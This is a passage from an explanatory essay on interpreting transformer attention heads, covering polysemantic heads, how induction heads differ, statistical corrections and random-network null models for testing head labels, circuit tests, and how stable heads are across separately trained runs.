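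Researchers found a similar mixture in head 1.4 of a small transformer with four attention layers and no MLPs. In a study of how this model completes Python documentation, the head had acted as a previous-token head in one part of the prompt and an induction head in another. The researchers then sorted about 5 million rows of its attention, taken from 5,000 training texts. Attention to the last few tokens was the most common behavior, but many rows fitted none of their categories. Some of those followed another clear pattern, in which the head attended from the indentation of one line of code to a more indented line.

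To test whether the behaviors mattered, the researchers built prompts for three of them and forced the head to attend only to the start token at the critical position.

| Behavior | Correct top prediction, intact | Correct top prediction, attention redirected | Mean probability of correct token, intact | Mean probability, attention redirected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 93% | 25% | 0.28 | 0.09 |
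| Bigger indentation | 100% | 4% | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Previous tokens | 100% | 80% | 0.87 | 0.40 |

Redirecting the attention at other positions made little difference. The model therefore depends on this head for at least three things. A researcher who had tried only one set of prompts would have found strong causal evidence for an incomplete label.

### How common are polysemantic heads?

In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) surveyed all 144 heads in GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite a model's internal vectors as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many correspond to something recognizable, such as "this sentence is a question".

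Kissane and colleagues trained one autoencoder per layer on the outputs of all 12 heads placed end to end, before the output matrix. Each feature d_i therefore has a slice d_i,k for every head k, and the relative length of the slice estimates that head's share of the feature:

`share of head k in feature i = ‖d_i,k‖ / Σ_j ‖d_i,j‖`

If one head's slice has length 3 and the other eleven have length 0.1, that head's share is 3/4.1, or 73 percent.

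For each head, they read the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 percent of the heads perform at least two tasks. They confirmed that head 10.2 does so without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes the random-looking characters in links to Twitter pictures. On test sets for both tasks, ablating head 10.2 hurt performance more than ablating any other head in its layer.

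The 90 percent figure is a rough estimate. It rests largely on one researcher's reading of ten features per head, and Kissane and colleagues say they may have missed some heads with a single function. An autoencoder can also make one function look like many. Theirs produced hundreds of separate induction features, each for predicting a particular word such as "board". Anyone who knows about induction will see that these belong together, but features from a less familiar function might look unrelated. The opposite error is also possible, because ten features may be too few to reveal a head's rarer tasks.

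Newer models have heads with several uses too. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) tested models including Gemma 3 1B and Qwen 2.5 1.5B by raising a head's attention to a chosen relation between tokens. For some heads, this improved translation across different relations, language pairs and grammatical problems. The test covers only relations that researchers can specify in advance, so these heads may have other uses.

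### Several functions in one head, or one function in several heads

A head can be polysemantic without sharing its functions with other heads. Luger and colleagues explain this by comparing heads with MLP neurons. An active neuron adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. If it responds to both years and line breaks, it writes in the same direction for both, so later layers need other neurons to tell them apart. Researchers call this spreading of features over shared units superposition.

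A head's output can point in many directions, so it could write along one when it connects the parts of a year and along another when it connects line breaks. A later layer could then read either signal from that head alone. Polysemantic heads don't necessarily involve superposition, and Luger and colleagues haven't determined whether the line-width head does. They suggest trying to construct three separate heads, each with one of that head's behaviors, and checking whether the three together reproduce the original output.

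One function can also be spread over several heads. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues suspected that this happens but knew of no confirmed example in a real language model where the function is hard to see in any single head. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (October 2026) splits a model's weights into components that can span several heads. In the attention layer it examined most closely, most components did, including those for attending to the previous token. Each of these heads might still be interpretable on its own, so this may not be the kind of example Luger and colleagues were looking for. Still, a head labeled a "previous-token head" can be doing only part of an operation that several heads perform together.

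### Too loose to test

The answer selection head in Claude Haiku 3.5 raises a different problem because, outside multiple-choice questions, its OV circuit still copied the content stored at the token it attended to. Its QK circuit connected tokens where the model was about to produce output with tokens the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues saw this in multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and a dialogue between two speakers.

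These cases follow the same general pattern, but different features were active in each. The head could therefore have one broad function or many narrow ones that share a template. Plotting its queries, keys and outputs showed no separate clusters, which didn't settle which explanation is right.

The weights partly support the idea that the answer selection head has one function. Luger and colleagues took the feature for "correct answer" and asked which other features the head's key matrix maps close to it. They found features for other kinds of relevant content, although these were nearly at right angles to one another in the residual stream. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features mapped closest to a year feature were all about years. So the answer selection head seems to treat many kinds of relevance as equivalent.

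Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer selection head has a single function, but they aren't fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and have no description precise enough to test on new ones. The label "attends to whatever is relevant" could fit almost any link after the fact. It would have excellent coverage, but nobody could calculate its accuracy without a rule for identifying the relevant token before seeing where the head attends.

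### A rule that holds in 98 percent of test sentences

Another head in the same model attends mostly between places, people and teams. It attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although the basketball player Jason Kidd is better known for playing for the Nets. Examples like this contradicted the obvious guess that the head connects things that belong together. Luger and colleagues suspected that it instead attends to whatever doesn't belong, a behavior they call same-set suppression.

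They tested this idea with 185 sentences that each listed five cities and said they were all in one country, although one was foreign. In 98 percent of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others. A head that ignored nationality would do this about 20 percent of the time.

The QK circuit shows how the rule works. Cosine similarity runs from −1 for vectors in opposite directions to 1 for vectors in the same direction. In the residual stream, a country and its cities have an average similarity of +0.17. After the head applies its query and key matrices, the average is −0.47 for a country's own cities and about 0 for foreign ones. This reversal lowers the head's attention to the country's own cities.

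Luger and colleagues couldn't apply the label cleanly when they went back to ordinary text, despite its 98 percent accuracy and the mechanism they had found in the weights. Some of the head's strong examples had nothing to do with places. In others, all the places came from one region, so there was no odd one out. They concluded that they had isolated part of what the head does with places. They don't report coverage, and all 185 sentences followed a single template, so the 98 percent accuracy is little evidence of how often the rule would hold elsewhere.

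One puzzling example fit the rule on closer inspection. In a text about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated word "a". An earlier head had attended from that "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit and written Zambia-related features at the "a" position. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With the other 51 African countries the median was 0.27, so the effect was real but usually much weaker than in the original sentence. A count based only on the visible words would have scored this link against the label. Low coverage can therefore result from checking tokens when the head is responding to features.

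### What counts as a match in induction

The induction label raises the same questions, because the rule "attend to what followed an earlier match" doesn't specify what a match is. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5 that look redundant on the standard test. Kissane and colleagues found that head 5.5 has an induction score of about 0.7 when a single token matches. Head 5.1 scores below 0.3 in that case, but above 0.7 when two or more tokens in a row match. When they replaced the earlier of two matching tokens in real text with a random one, the average score of head 5.1 fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43.

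Other heads can match tokens that are different from each other. HeadVis found induction heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 that match words across languages, words with their opposites, "aunt" with "uncle", or the first item of one list with the first item of another. Luger and colleagues call this fuzzy induction. Heads in early layers mostly do literal copying, and the fuzzier forms appear in the middle layers. The usual induction score misses fuzzy induction because it counts only repeated tokens.

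Heads can also differ in the unit they copy. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) distinguishes token induction heads, which copy one token at a time, from concept induction heads, which copy whole words or names. The model receives a word like "waxwing" as three tokens: "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word appears a second time, a token induction head attends to the earlier "w", while a concept induction head attends to the earlier "wing", where the model has assembled the word's meaning.

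To find the concept heads, Feucht and colleagues put random tokens before a word and then repeated the sequence. They took a head's output from just before the word's second appearance and inserted it into a prompt where the word hadn't appeared earlier. The concept score is the resulting rise in the probability of "ax", the token after next. A head that raises this probability is probably carrying more than the next token. For token heads, they replaced the word with random tokens and measured the rise in the next token's probability. As a control, they checked whether heads also raise the probability of the token after next in random sequences. Some did, but by at most a third as much as the best concept heads.

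In four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, the rankings of concept induction heads and token induction heads had little overlap. Ablating the two kinds of head in Llama-2-7B also had different effects. Without its concept induction heads, the model got worse at translating lists of words and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. Ablating the token induction heads made it fail at copying nonsense, though it could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either ablation. With 32 token induction heads ablated, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat.

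The boundary isn't perfectly sharp. In Llama-2-7B, the head with the third-highest token score also attends to the ends of words. In Pythia-6.9B, the effects of ablating token heads were less clear. The difference also shrank for words made of a single token, where copying a token and copying a word are nearly the same task. In both Llama models, the head with the highest concept score was also the strongest function vector head. But when Feucht and colleagues transferred head outputs between translation prompts, those from the concept heads changed which word the model produced, while those from the function vector heads changed the language it used.

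In ordinary text, a common word such as "the" has many different successors, which poses another problem for the label. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, studied induction heads in layer 15 of Qwen2.5-1.5B using a line of Shakespeare repeated seven times. One head attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first and one to all of them. They then mixed three scrambled versions of the line, so that the same word had different successors in different versions. After a few repetitions, most of the heads attended mainly to successors from the matching version. Although all of these heads qualify as induction heads, the rule "attend to what followed last time" would mispredict where several of them attend.

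The broad label can still be useful for describing the group. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) ablated all the induction heads in three Qwen2.5 models and tested the models on predicting artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. The label "induction head" was therefore specific enough to predict which heads this task depends on, but predicting where a single head attends in ordinary text requires a narrower label that specifies what kind of match the head uses and which successor it attends to when there are several.

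## Comparing the label with what random networks produce

The more labels a researcher tries on a model, the more of them will fit by chance. If no head in GPT-2 small had any of 20 functions, and each test wrongly accepted 5 percent of heads, the 2,880 tests would produce about 144 false labels, an average of one per head. Retesting those labels on fresh text at the same standard would leave about seven.

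### Correcting for the number of tests

A p-value is the probability of getting a score at least this high if the head doesn't have the function. The Bonferroni correction divides the highest acceptable p-value by the number of tests. A researcher who would accept 0.05 for a single test now accepts only

`0.05 / 2,880 ≈ 0.000017`

The chance of any false label in the whole search is then at most 5 percent. This holds even when the tests are related, which they often are because a head that scores high for one function tends to score high for similar ones. However, many weak but real functions will also fail.

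The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is more lenient and aims to keep false labels to an average of 5 percent of those accepted. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k / 2,880, and accepts every label up to that rank. To accept 100 labels, the 100th p-value has to be 0.0017 or less, and about five of the 100 may be false. That error rate is tolerable in a catalogue of heads, but a paper about a single head needs the stricter rule.

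Both corrections require an honest count. Trying three versions of each score makes 8,640 tests, even if only one version appears in the paper.

Both also require a p-value, which depends on how the researcher assumes a head without the function would behave. If the researcher assumes it would spread its attention evenly, a head that merely favors recent tokens will pass as a previous-token head at any corrected threshold, given enough text.

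### The dead salmon

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis that was standard at the time found small regions of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The analysis tested many regions without correcting for how many it tested.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has a similar problem. It uses "dead salmon" for cases where a full analysis produces an explanation for a system with no relevant mechanism. It cites examples from most of the field's main methods, including circuit discovery and sparse autoencoders.

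The paper's example runs 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with entirely random weights and averages the vectors at each layer. It then tests whether the main directions of variation correlate with whether a review is positive or negative. Some do at the 5 percent level, although the network was never trained. The paper says that correcting for the number of tests should remove these correlations.

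The researchers also trained a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a property from a model's internal vectors, on the random network. It predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences held out from its training, probably because a random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so traces of words like "awful" survive. This result is harder to dismiss than the first because the probe found real information, even though the network hadn't computed anything about sentiment.

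The paper distinguishes four kinds of failure, all of which can affect a head's label:

- Estimation error: the score would change with another sample of text or another random seed, or the researcher ignored the number of tests.
- Misspecification: even the best label under consideration describes the head badly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible labels fit the evidence equally well.
- Mismatch between measurement and claim: a researcher measures where a head attends, for example, and reports what it writes.

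The random BERT result involves both estimation error and a mismatch between the evidence and the claim, because a probe's accuracy shows that information is present but not that the network computes it. Ordinary statistics can deal with estimation error, and comparisons with null models reveal many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to resolve because more data of the same kind doesn't help.

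### What each null model tests

A good null model lacks the claimed function but otherwise resembles the real model as closely as possible. There are several ways to build one, and each tests something different about a label.

| Null model | What the researcher changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random weights | Redraws every weight, keeping the architecture and the text | Would the architecture and the text give this score without any learning? |
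| One reinitialised block | Redraws the weights of one layer and leaves the others trained | Did this layer learn the function, or do the vectors entering it already explain the score? |
| Rotated activations | Rotates all the vectors at one layer at random, keeping their lengths and the angles between them | Does the result depend on the specific directions the model uses, or only on their overall geometry? |
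| Shuffled labels | Reassigns the correct answers among the examples at random | Could the method fit arbitrary answers this well? |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Uses a copy of the model saved early in training | Did the function come from later training, or was early learning enough? |

The right control depends on the claim. To test the BERT head that finds direct objects, a researcher could shuffle the labels by scoring the head against the grammar of other sentences of the same length. Any general tendency to attend to nearby words would still raise its score, but tracking the sentence's own grammar would not. Rotation is a weak test of a linear probe, which can learn the rotated directions, but it disrupts a head, because the head's trained QK circuit still reads the original ones.

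A partly trained checkpoint is a closer comparison than a random network. Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appear in Pythia models at about step 1,000. A checkpoint from a few hundred steps earlier should already reflect which words are common but not yet contain induction heads.

None of these comparisons requires training another language model, although the last one needs saved checkpoints. Rotations, shuffled labels and single reinitialised blocks each need at most one extra run of the model.

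### Testing against 20 random networks

To turn a set of null models into a p-value, *The Dead Salmons* uses a Monte Carlo test, which estimates probabilities from repeated random draws:

`p = (1 + number of null models scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)`

where B is the number of null models. Suppose the best induction head in a trained model scores 0.62. The researcher runs the same search in 20 random networks and records the best score from each. If none reaches 0.62, the p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. If one does, it is 2/21, or 0.095, and the label fails at the 5 percent level.

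The added 1 counts the trained model as one of the 21 networks. If training made no difference, the trained model would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first one time in 21.

Recording the best score from each random network also corrects for having searched 144 heads, because every network gets the same number of chances. Testing all 2,880 combinations separately with a Bonferroni correction would take far more random networks. With B networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(B + 1), so the researcher would need 57,599 of them before any label could pass.

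The p-value doesn't take into account the size of the gap, which can be persuasive on its own. With one random network, the p-value can't fall below 1/2. But the best direct-object head in BERT-large beat its random counterpart by more than 70 points, which was enough to show that training had made a difference without testing 19 more random networks.

*The Dead Salmons* applies the test to three probes, using 100 null models for each. For sentiment, probes on every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing on 1,000 sentences. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions, though the later layers trended upward.

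For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only BERT's middle layers beat the random networks. According to the paper, this doesn't show that the other layers lack the information. Much of it is already in the word vectors and remains after passing through random layers, so guessing is the wrong baseline for measuring what the model has computed.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the internal vectors of Pythia 160M. The null models kept the trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45 percent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 percent after all the random layers, but rose slightly with the trained layers. By the final layers, the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the random ones, so this probe detected something the layers had learned. Comparing the probe only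 with guessing would have wrongly attributed the geography already in the word vectors to the layers.

### Descriptions of features in random transformers

Heap and colleagues ran a similar comparison for sparse autoencoders, which break a model's vectors into features. They trained autoencoders on the residual stream of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in five versions:

- the trained model;
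- the model with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
- the same, but with the trained embedding and unembedding matrices left in place;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control, which was the trained model with fresh random noise in place of each word's vector, so that the same word never looked the same twice.

They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model describe each one from the texts that activated it most. They then gave the Llama model texts with certain tokens marked and had it judge, from the description, which markings were correct.

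In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. The random versions scored relatively low in the smallest model, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Training the autoencoders on ten times as much text didn't change the overall pattern in the two model sizes tested.

The features themselves were quite different. Before training, one feature in the 6.9-billion-parameter model responded to the word "trainers" whether the text was about tennis coaches or running shoes. A feature that responds to a single word is easy to describe and check, so it scores well without any learning.

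To measure this difference, Heap and colleagues used entropy to calculate how widely each feature's activation was spread across tokens. Entropy is 0 if one token accounts for all the activation and 2 bits if four tokens share it equally. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, while the activation of features from the random versions stayed concentrated on one or a few tokens. The trained 6.9-billion-parameter model also had some features that were spread over many tokens and still well described, which the average description score did not show.

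Random networks may give such tidy features because language already has the structure that autoencoders detect and random layers preserve it, or because random layers add some structure of their own. Heap and colleagues found some support for both explanations in toy models and left the question open.

They studied the residual stream, so their numbers don't carry over directly to attention heads. But a random QK circuit also consistently scores some pairs of words higher than others, and a language model shown the highest-scoring pairs could well find a theme in them. The random-matrix check that Elhelo and Geva ran for their relation scores would therefore be just as useful for labels written by a language model.

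### Random circuits inside a trained model

A null model can also be built from a trained network. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) compared published circuits with random circuits drawn from the same trained model. This tests whether the chosen parts matter more than other parts of the model, but not whether an untrained network would do as well.

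They examined six circuits, treating each as a set of connections between heads and MLPs. Two came from models that researchers had built to run a known program, so the correct circuit was known in advance. The other four came from trained models. Two of these were from GPT-2 small: the John and Mary circuit and a "greater-than" circuit, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year. The induction circuit came from a two-layer model, and the docstring circuit came from the four-layer model that completes Python documentation.

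The first three tests compare a circuit with an ideal one. The equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model each do better on about half the examples, give or take 10 percentage points. The independence test checks whether the model's performance with the circuit removed is unrelated to its normal performance. The minimality test checks whether every connection in the circuit matters more than connections on random paths that the researchers added to it. Because this test covers many connections, they applied a Bonferroni correction.

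| Circuit | Examples where it beats the full model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 3% | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| John and Mary | 24% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Greater-than | 7% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Docstring | 10% | Fails | Fails | Unclear |

The two built-in circuits passed all three tests, so a circuit can meet the standard. The docstring result is unclear because Shi and colleagues count that circuit as minimal in the main text but report in the appendix that fewer than half its connections differed significantly from the random ones. They could also remove about 20 percent of the connections in the John and Mary circuit, and about half of those in the greater-than circuit, without making either a worse match for the model.

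Even so, these circuits are not arbitrary. In a more lenient test against 100 random circuits, both GPT-2 circuits matched the full model's performance significantly better than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections, and the other two did better than random circuits containing 30 percent.

Damage from removal was a less reliable measure. Removing any of the four circuits did more harm than removing random circuits of the same size from the rest of the model. But for both GPT-2 circuits, removing the entire model did less harm than removing the circuit alone. This happened when the researchers replaced activations with those from altered sentences, but not when they replaced them with zeros. Large damage from removal can therefore come partly from the choice of replacement.

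### When several explanations fit

Beating a null model shows that a label captures something, but a rival label may capture it equally well. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the evidence, apart from variants that differ in ways the researcher has agreed to ignore. *The Dead Salmons* gives two reasons why an explanation may not be identifiable.

Underspecification means that more than one explanation fits the observations equally well. For example, when blocks of 25 tokens repeat, induction and "attends 24 tokens back" predict the same attention. Researchers can address this by narrowing the range of acceptable explanations or, in this example, by varying the block length.

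A behavior is overdetermined when the model contains more than one mechanism that could produce it, as with GPT-2's backup name movers. The remedy in this case is a more targeted intervention. In the paper's example, two components, A and B, each copy a single input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. An analyst sets some of the components to 0 and tests whether the remaining circuit behaves like the whole model.

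| System | Output when X = 0 | Output when X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, all three circuits match the model perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit leaves a tie between A and B. Forcing each component to 1 identifies the right circuit, because only the circuit with both components still behaves like the model. In a real network, it is hard to know which components to force, because the alternative routes may be active only in some contexts and nobody has a list of them in advance.

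### Counting every explanation

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how many explanations can fit a network by searching networks small enough to examine exhaustively. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They tried both of the usual approaches. A researcher can first find the important parts of a network and then ask what they compute, as when someone names a head found by ablation. Or the researcher can start with an algorithm and look for the parts that carry it out, as in a search for induction heads.

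Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits in one tiny network that each computed XOR perfectly on their own. These circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations as sets of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations of the same network. They also started from candidate algorithms and checked whether these could be mapped onto the network. They tried only two, and both fitted perfectly, with 159 ways of placing them in the network.

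Some of these explanations differ less than the total suggests. In another XOR network, two earlier neurons compute NAND, which is 1 unless both inputs are 1, and NOR, which is 1 only if both inputs are 0. The researchers could read a later neuron either as "NAND or NOR" or as just "NAND". The two readings disagree only if NOR is 1 while NAND is 0, which is impossible because both inputs would have to be 0 and 1 at once. Explanations that place the computation in different neurons are more serious rivals, because they predict different results when someone intervenes.

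As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with the parts, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network to compute more logic gates at once, up to four, reduced the number of explanations, presumably because the network had less spare capacity for each gate. This is mildly encouraging, because a language model learns far more than four tasks.

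Méloux and colleagues also found several explanations for untrained networks that computed a logic gate by chance.

One could object that these networks receive far less varied inputs than a language model, and that more varied inputs would rule out more explanations. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem could shrink in larger models, but say somebody has to show why. They also tested a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. In its last few layers alone, they found 3,209 circuits that reproduced those layers' part of the computation, though they couldn't search the earlier layers.

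### Is a random network a fair comparison?

The most common criticism of random networks as a baseline is that they are too easy to beat, and *The Dead Salmons* also treats them as a low bar. A trained network differs from a random one in nearly everything it has learned, so beating the random one shows that training made a difference, but not that the label describes that difference correctly. For example, BERT-large's best adjective head easily beat random weights but only narrowly beat guessing by position. Random weights are most useful as a quick way to reject labels, and any label that passes needs to be tested against a stricter baseline.

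Another reply is that structure in a random network can be real. Heap and colleagues acknowledge that a random transformer still performs a basic computation, such as preserving the sparse structure of its input, which an autoencoder may describe faithfully. They also point to work in which transformers learned simple algorithms when researchers trained only the embeddings and left the other weights random. The untrained heads in such a model could take part in a learned behavior, so a head with random weights may still have a function.

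This is a good reason to interpret a null result carefully, but it doesn't justify a label that goes beyond what the head responds to. If a random head favors the word "papers", a researcher can accurately say that it responds to "papers", but not that it tracks academic writing. When the trained and random networks score the same, the researcher can keep the narrower description but has no evidence that training produced the function.

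A researcher browsing heads for ideas doesn't need a p-value for each one, and *The Dead Salmons* says its framework isn't meant for such exploratory work. But if a paper presents one of those ideas as a finding, it needs to test the idea on text other than the examples that suggested it, using a comparison that could have counted against it.

Some researchers also doubt that an explanation has to be unique. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions. If two labels for a head both allow someone to predict and control a model, perhaps that is enough. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, provided the researcher says what the explanation is for. But unlike the two formulations, rival head labels may give the same predictions only on the text tried so far. Anyone using a label to predict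 what the model will do with new text still needs to know where the rival labels' predictions differ.

Simplicity rules out some needlessly complicated explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that it couldn't single one out in their networks. They ask whether a researcher should reject a quite different explanation because it uses one more node. The simplest explanation can also be wrong. In the example with A and B, either component alone is a simpler explanation than the pair, but only the pair predicts what happens when someone intervenes. "Attends 24 tokens back" is arguably a simpler rule than induction, but it would be the wrong label for a real induction head.

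## Matching heads between separately trained models

A label can pass every test inside one model and still describe only that training run. To check for this, a researcher can retrain the same architecture from different random starting weights and look for the same head. Head numbers don't correspond between runs, so the researcher first has to work out which heads to compare.

Attention patterns can be compared directly between separately trained models. The attention weight from token 7 to token 3 means the same thing in any two models that split the text into the same tokens. Query and key matrices are little help in matching heads because a head's internal coordinates are arbitrary. The residual stream's coordinates are arbitrary too, because the directions that store a given piece of information differ from one training run to the next.

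### A stability score for one head

Bali and colleagues compare heads by their attention patterns. They pick one training run as the anchor and score each of its heads in four steps:

1. Give the anchor and a second run the same prompt, write out each head's attention pattern as one long list of numbers, and take the cosine similarity of the two lists.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
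3. Do this for every head in the same layer of the second run, and keep the highest average.
4. Repeat with each of the other runs, and average the highest scores.

As a formula, the stability of head h is

`S(h) = (1 / R) · Σ_r max_g [ (1 / P) · Σ_p cos(A_h(p), A_g(p)) ]`

where A_h(p) is the head's pattern on prompt p, P is the number of prompts, R is the number of other runs, and g stands for each head in the same layer of run r. Attention weights are never negative, so the score lies between 0 and 1.

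In a text of three tokens, the first token can only attend to itself. A previous-token head attends from token 2 to token 1 and from token 3 to token 2. A head that always attends to the first token differs only in the third row of its attention pattern, where token 3 attends to token 1. The two patterns agree in two rows out of three, so their cosine similarity is 2/3, or 0.67.

### 1,210 training runs

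Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of the configurations cover every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two optimizers (the rules that update the weights during training). They trained each of these 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two configurations were 12-layer copies of GPT-2 small, one for each optimizer, which they trained 5 times each on 9 billion tokens. ChatGPT wrote the 100 test prompts, which include story openings, recipe steps and fragments of code.

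In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, stability was near 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, the least stable. In all the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40 and 80 percent of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models. Bali and colleagues conclude that universality is a matter of degree and depends on where a head is in the model and how the model was trained.

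The two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small are in this unstable middle region, but they may still be stable themselves, because a layer's average covers all its heads, including those nobody has named.

Some of the instability could also come from heads that hadn't finished forming. Bali and colleagues trained their smaller models on 2 billion tokens, while the induction heads that Olsson and colleagues tracked mostly formed between 2.5 and 5 billion. The comparison is loose, since Bali and colleagues updated the weights after every five passages and their models therefore got a great many updates from those tokens.

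Heads also looked less stable on longer prompts. Bali and colleagues tested this separately by cutting 20 passages to lengths from 5 to 50 words, so that each shorter prompt was the beginning of a longer one.

The choice of optimizer clearly affected how stable the heads were. The baseline was Adam without weight decay, and the alternative was AdamW with weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero at each update. Heads were more stable under AdamW in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, while shallow models with MLPs gained little. The models predicted text about equally well under both optimizers. So two labs that use the same architecture and data but different optimizers could get equally good models and still differ in how reproducible their heads are.

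The residual stream appeared more consistent between runs than the heads that write to it. Bali and colleagues compared it using centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar a model's vectors are for every pair of prompts, then how well those similarities agree between two runs. Rotating the coordinates doesn't change the result. Bali and colleagues suggest that training pushes the runs toward similar residual streams even when individual heads differ, which would help explain why the runs make similar predictions.

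I find that plausible, but the evidence is only suggestive, because the two scores are on different scales.

 CKA also compares the residual stream as a whole, so no part of it has to find its counterpart in the other run.

### What unrelated heads would score

A stability of 0.70 means little unless we know what two unrelated heads would score. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, uses only the definition of cosine similarity.

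The first row of the attention pattern is identical in every head. Suppose two heads each put all their weight on a single token in every row, and disagree in every row after the first. On a text of n tokens, each pattern contains n ones, and only one of them coincides, so the similarity is 1/n. If one head is focused in this way and the other spreads its attention evenly, the similarity is

`√(H_n / n)`, where `H_n = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/n`

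| Tokens | Two focused heads that disagree | One focused head, one even | Two even heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

As prompts grow from 5 to 50 tokens, the score for a mismatched pair falls by more than half, even though neither head's behavior changes. Some of the fall in stability on longer prompts may therefore come from the metric. Prompt length alone can't explain a fall for heads that match, since identical patterns score 1 at any length.

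Attention sinks, by contrast, raise the score. Suppose two heads both put 80 percent of their attention on the first token, and each puts the other 20 percent on a token that the other head ignores. Cosine similarity multiplies the weights together, so the large shared weight dominates and the pair scores about 0.94, even though the heads have no other token in common. Two inactive heads can therefore look like a stable pair, and such heads are common. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* found that, on average, more than 12 percent of heads are inactive, meaning that researchers could ablate them in specific contexts and keep accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1 percent of the original.

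The last column of the table poses the biggest problem for the metric. Two heads that spread their attention evenly get a perfect score whether or not they have learned anything. An untrained model with small enough random weights would score as almost perfectly stable in every layer, so it is a useful null model.

This also complicates the AdamW result. Smaller query and key weights produce smaller attention scores, so softmax spreads attention more evenly, which tends to raise the similarity between any two heads. Bali and colleagues found that layers with larger query weights were less stable in all 18 configurations with at least four layers, and the correlation was stronger than −0.6 in 14 of them. (They also report correlations of exactly 1 or −1 for the two-layer models, but any two points give a perfect correlation.) Weight decay may make training runs converge on the same functions,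 or it may only spread their attention more evenly. Comparing runs with equally sharp attention would help distinguish these explanations.

### The best of eight candidates

Taking the best match inflates the score further. If the similarity between unrelated heads followed a bell curve with an average of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10, a head's best match would average about 0.64 among 8 candidates and about 0.68 among 16. Averaging over 49 other runs makes this figure more precise but does not remove the inflation, because every run contributes a maximum. Bali and colleagues found a slightly smaller gap between the most and least stable layers in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with 8. Having more candidates may be part of the reason, since it raises scores most in layers where good matches are scarce.

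The inflation also depends on how much the heads in a layer resemble each other. Bali and colleagues compared each head with the others in its layer and found that heads were most distinctive in the middle layers and more alike in the early and late ones. They report this separately from the low stability of the middle layers, but the two findings may partly be the same, because if all the heads in a layer attend in similar ways, nearly any head from another run will be a good match.

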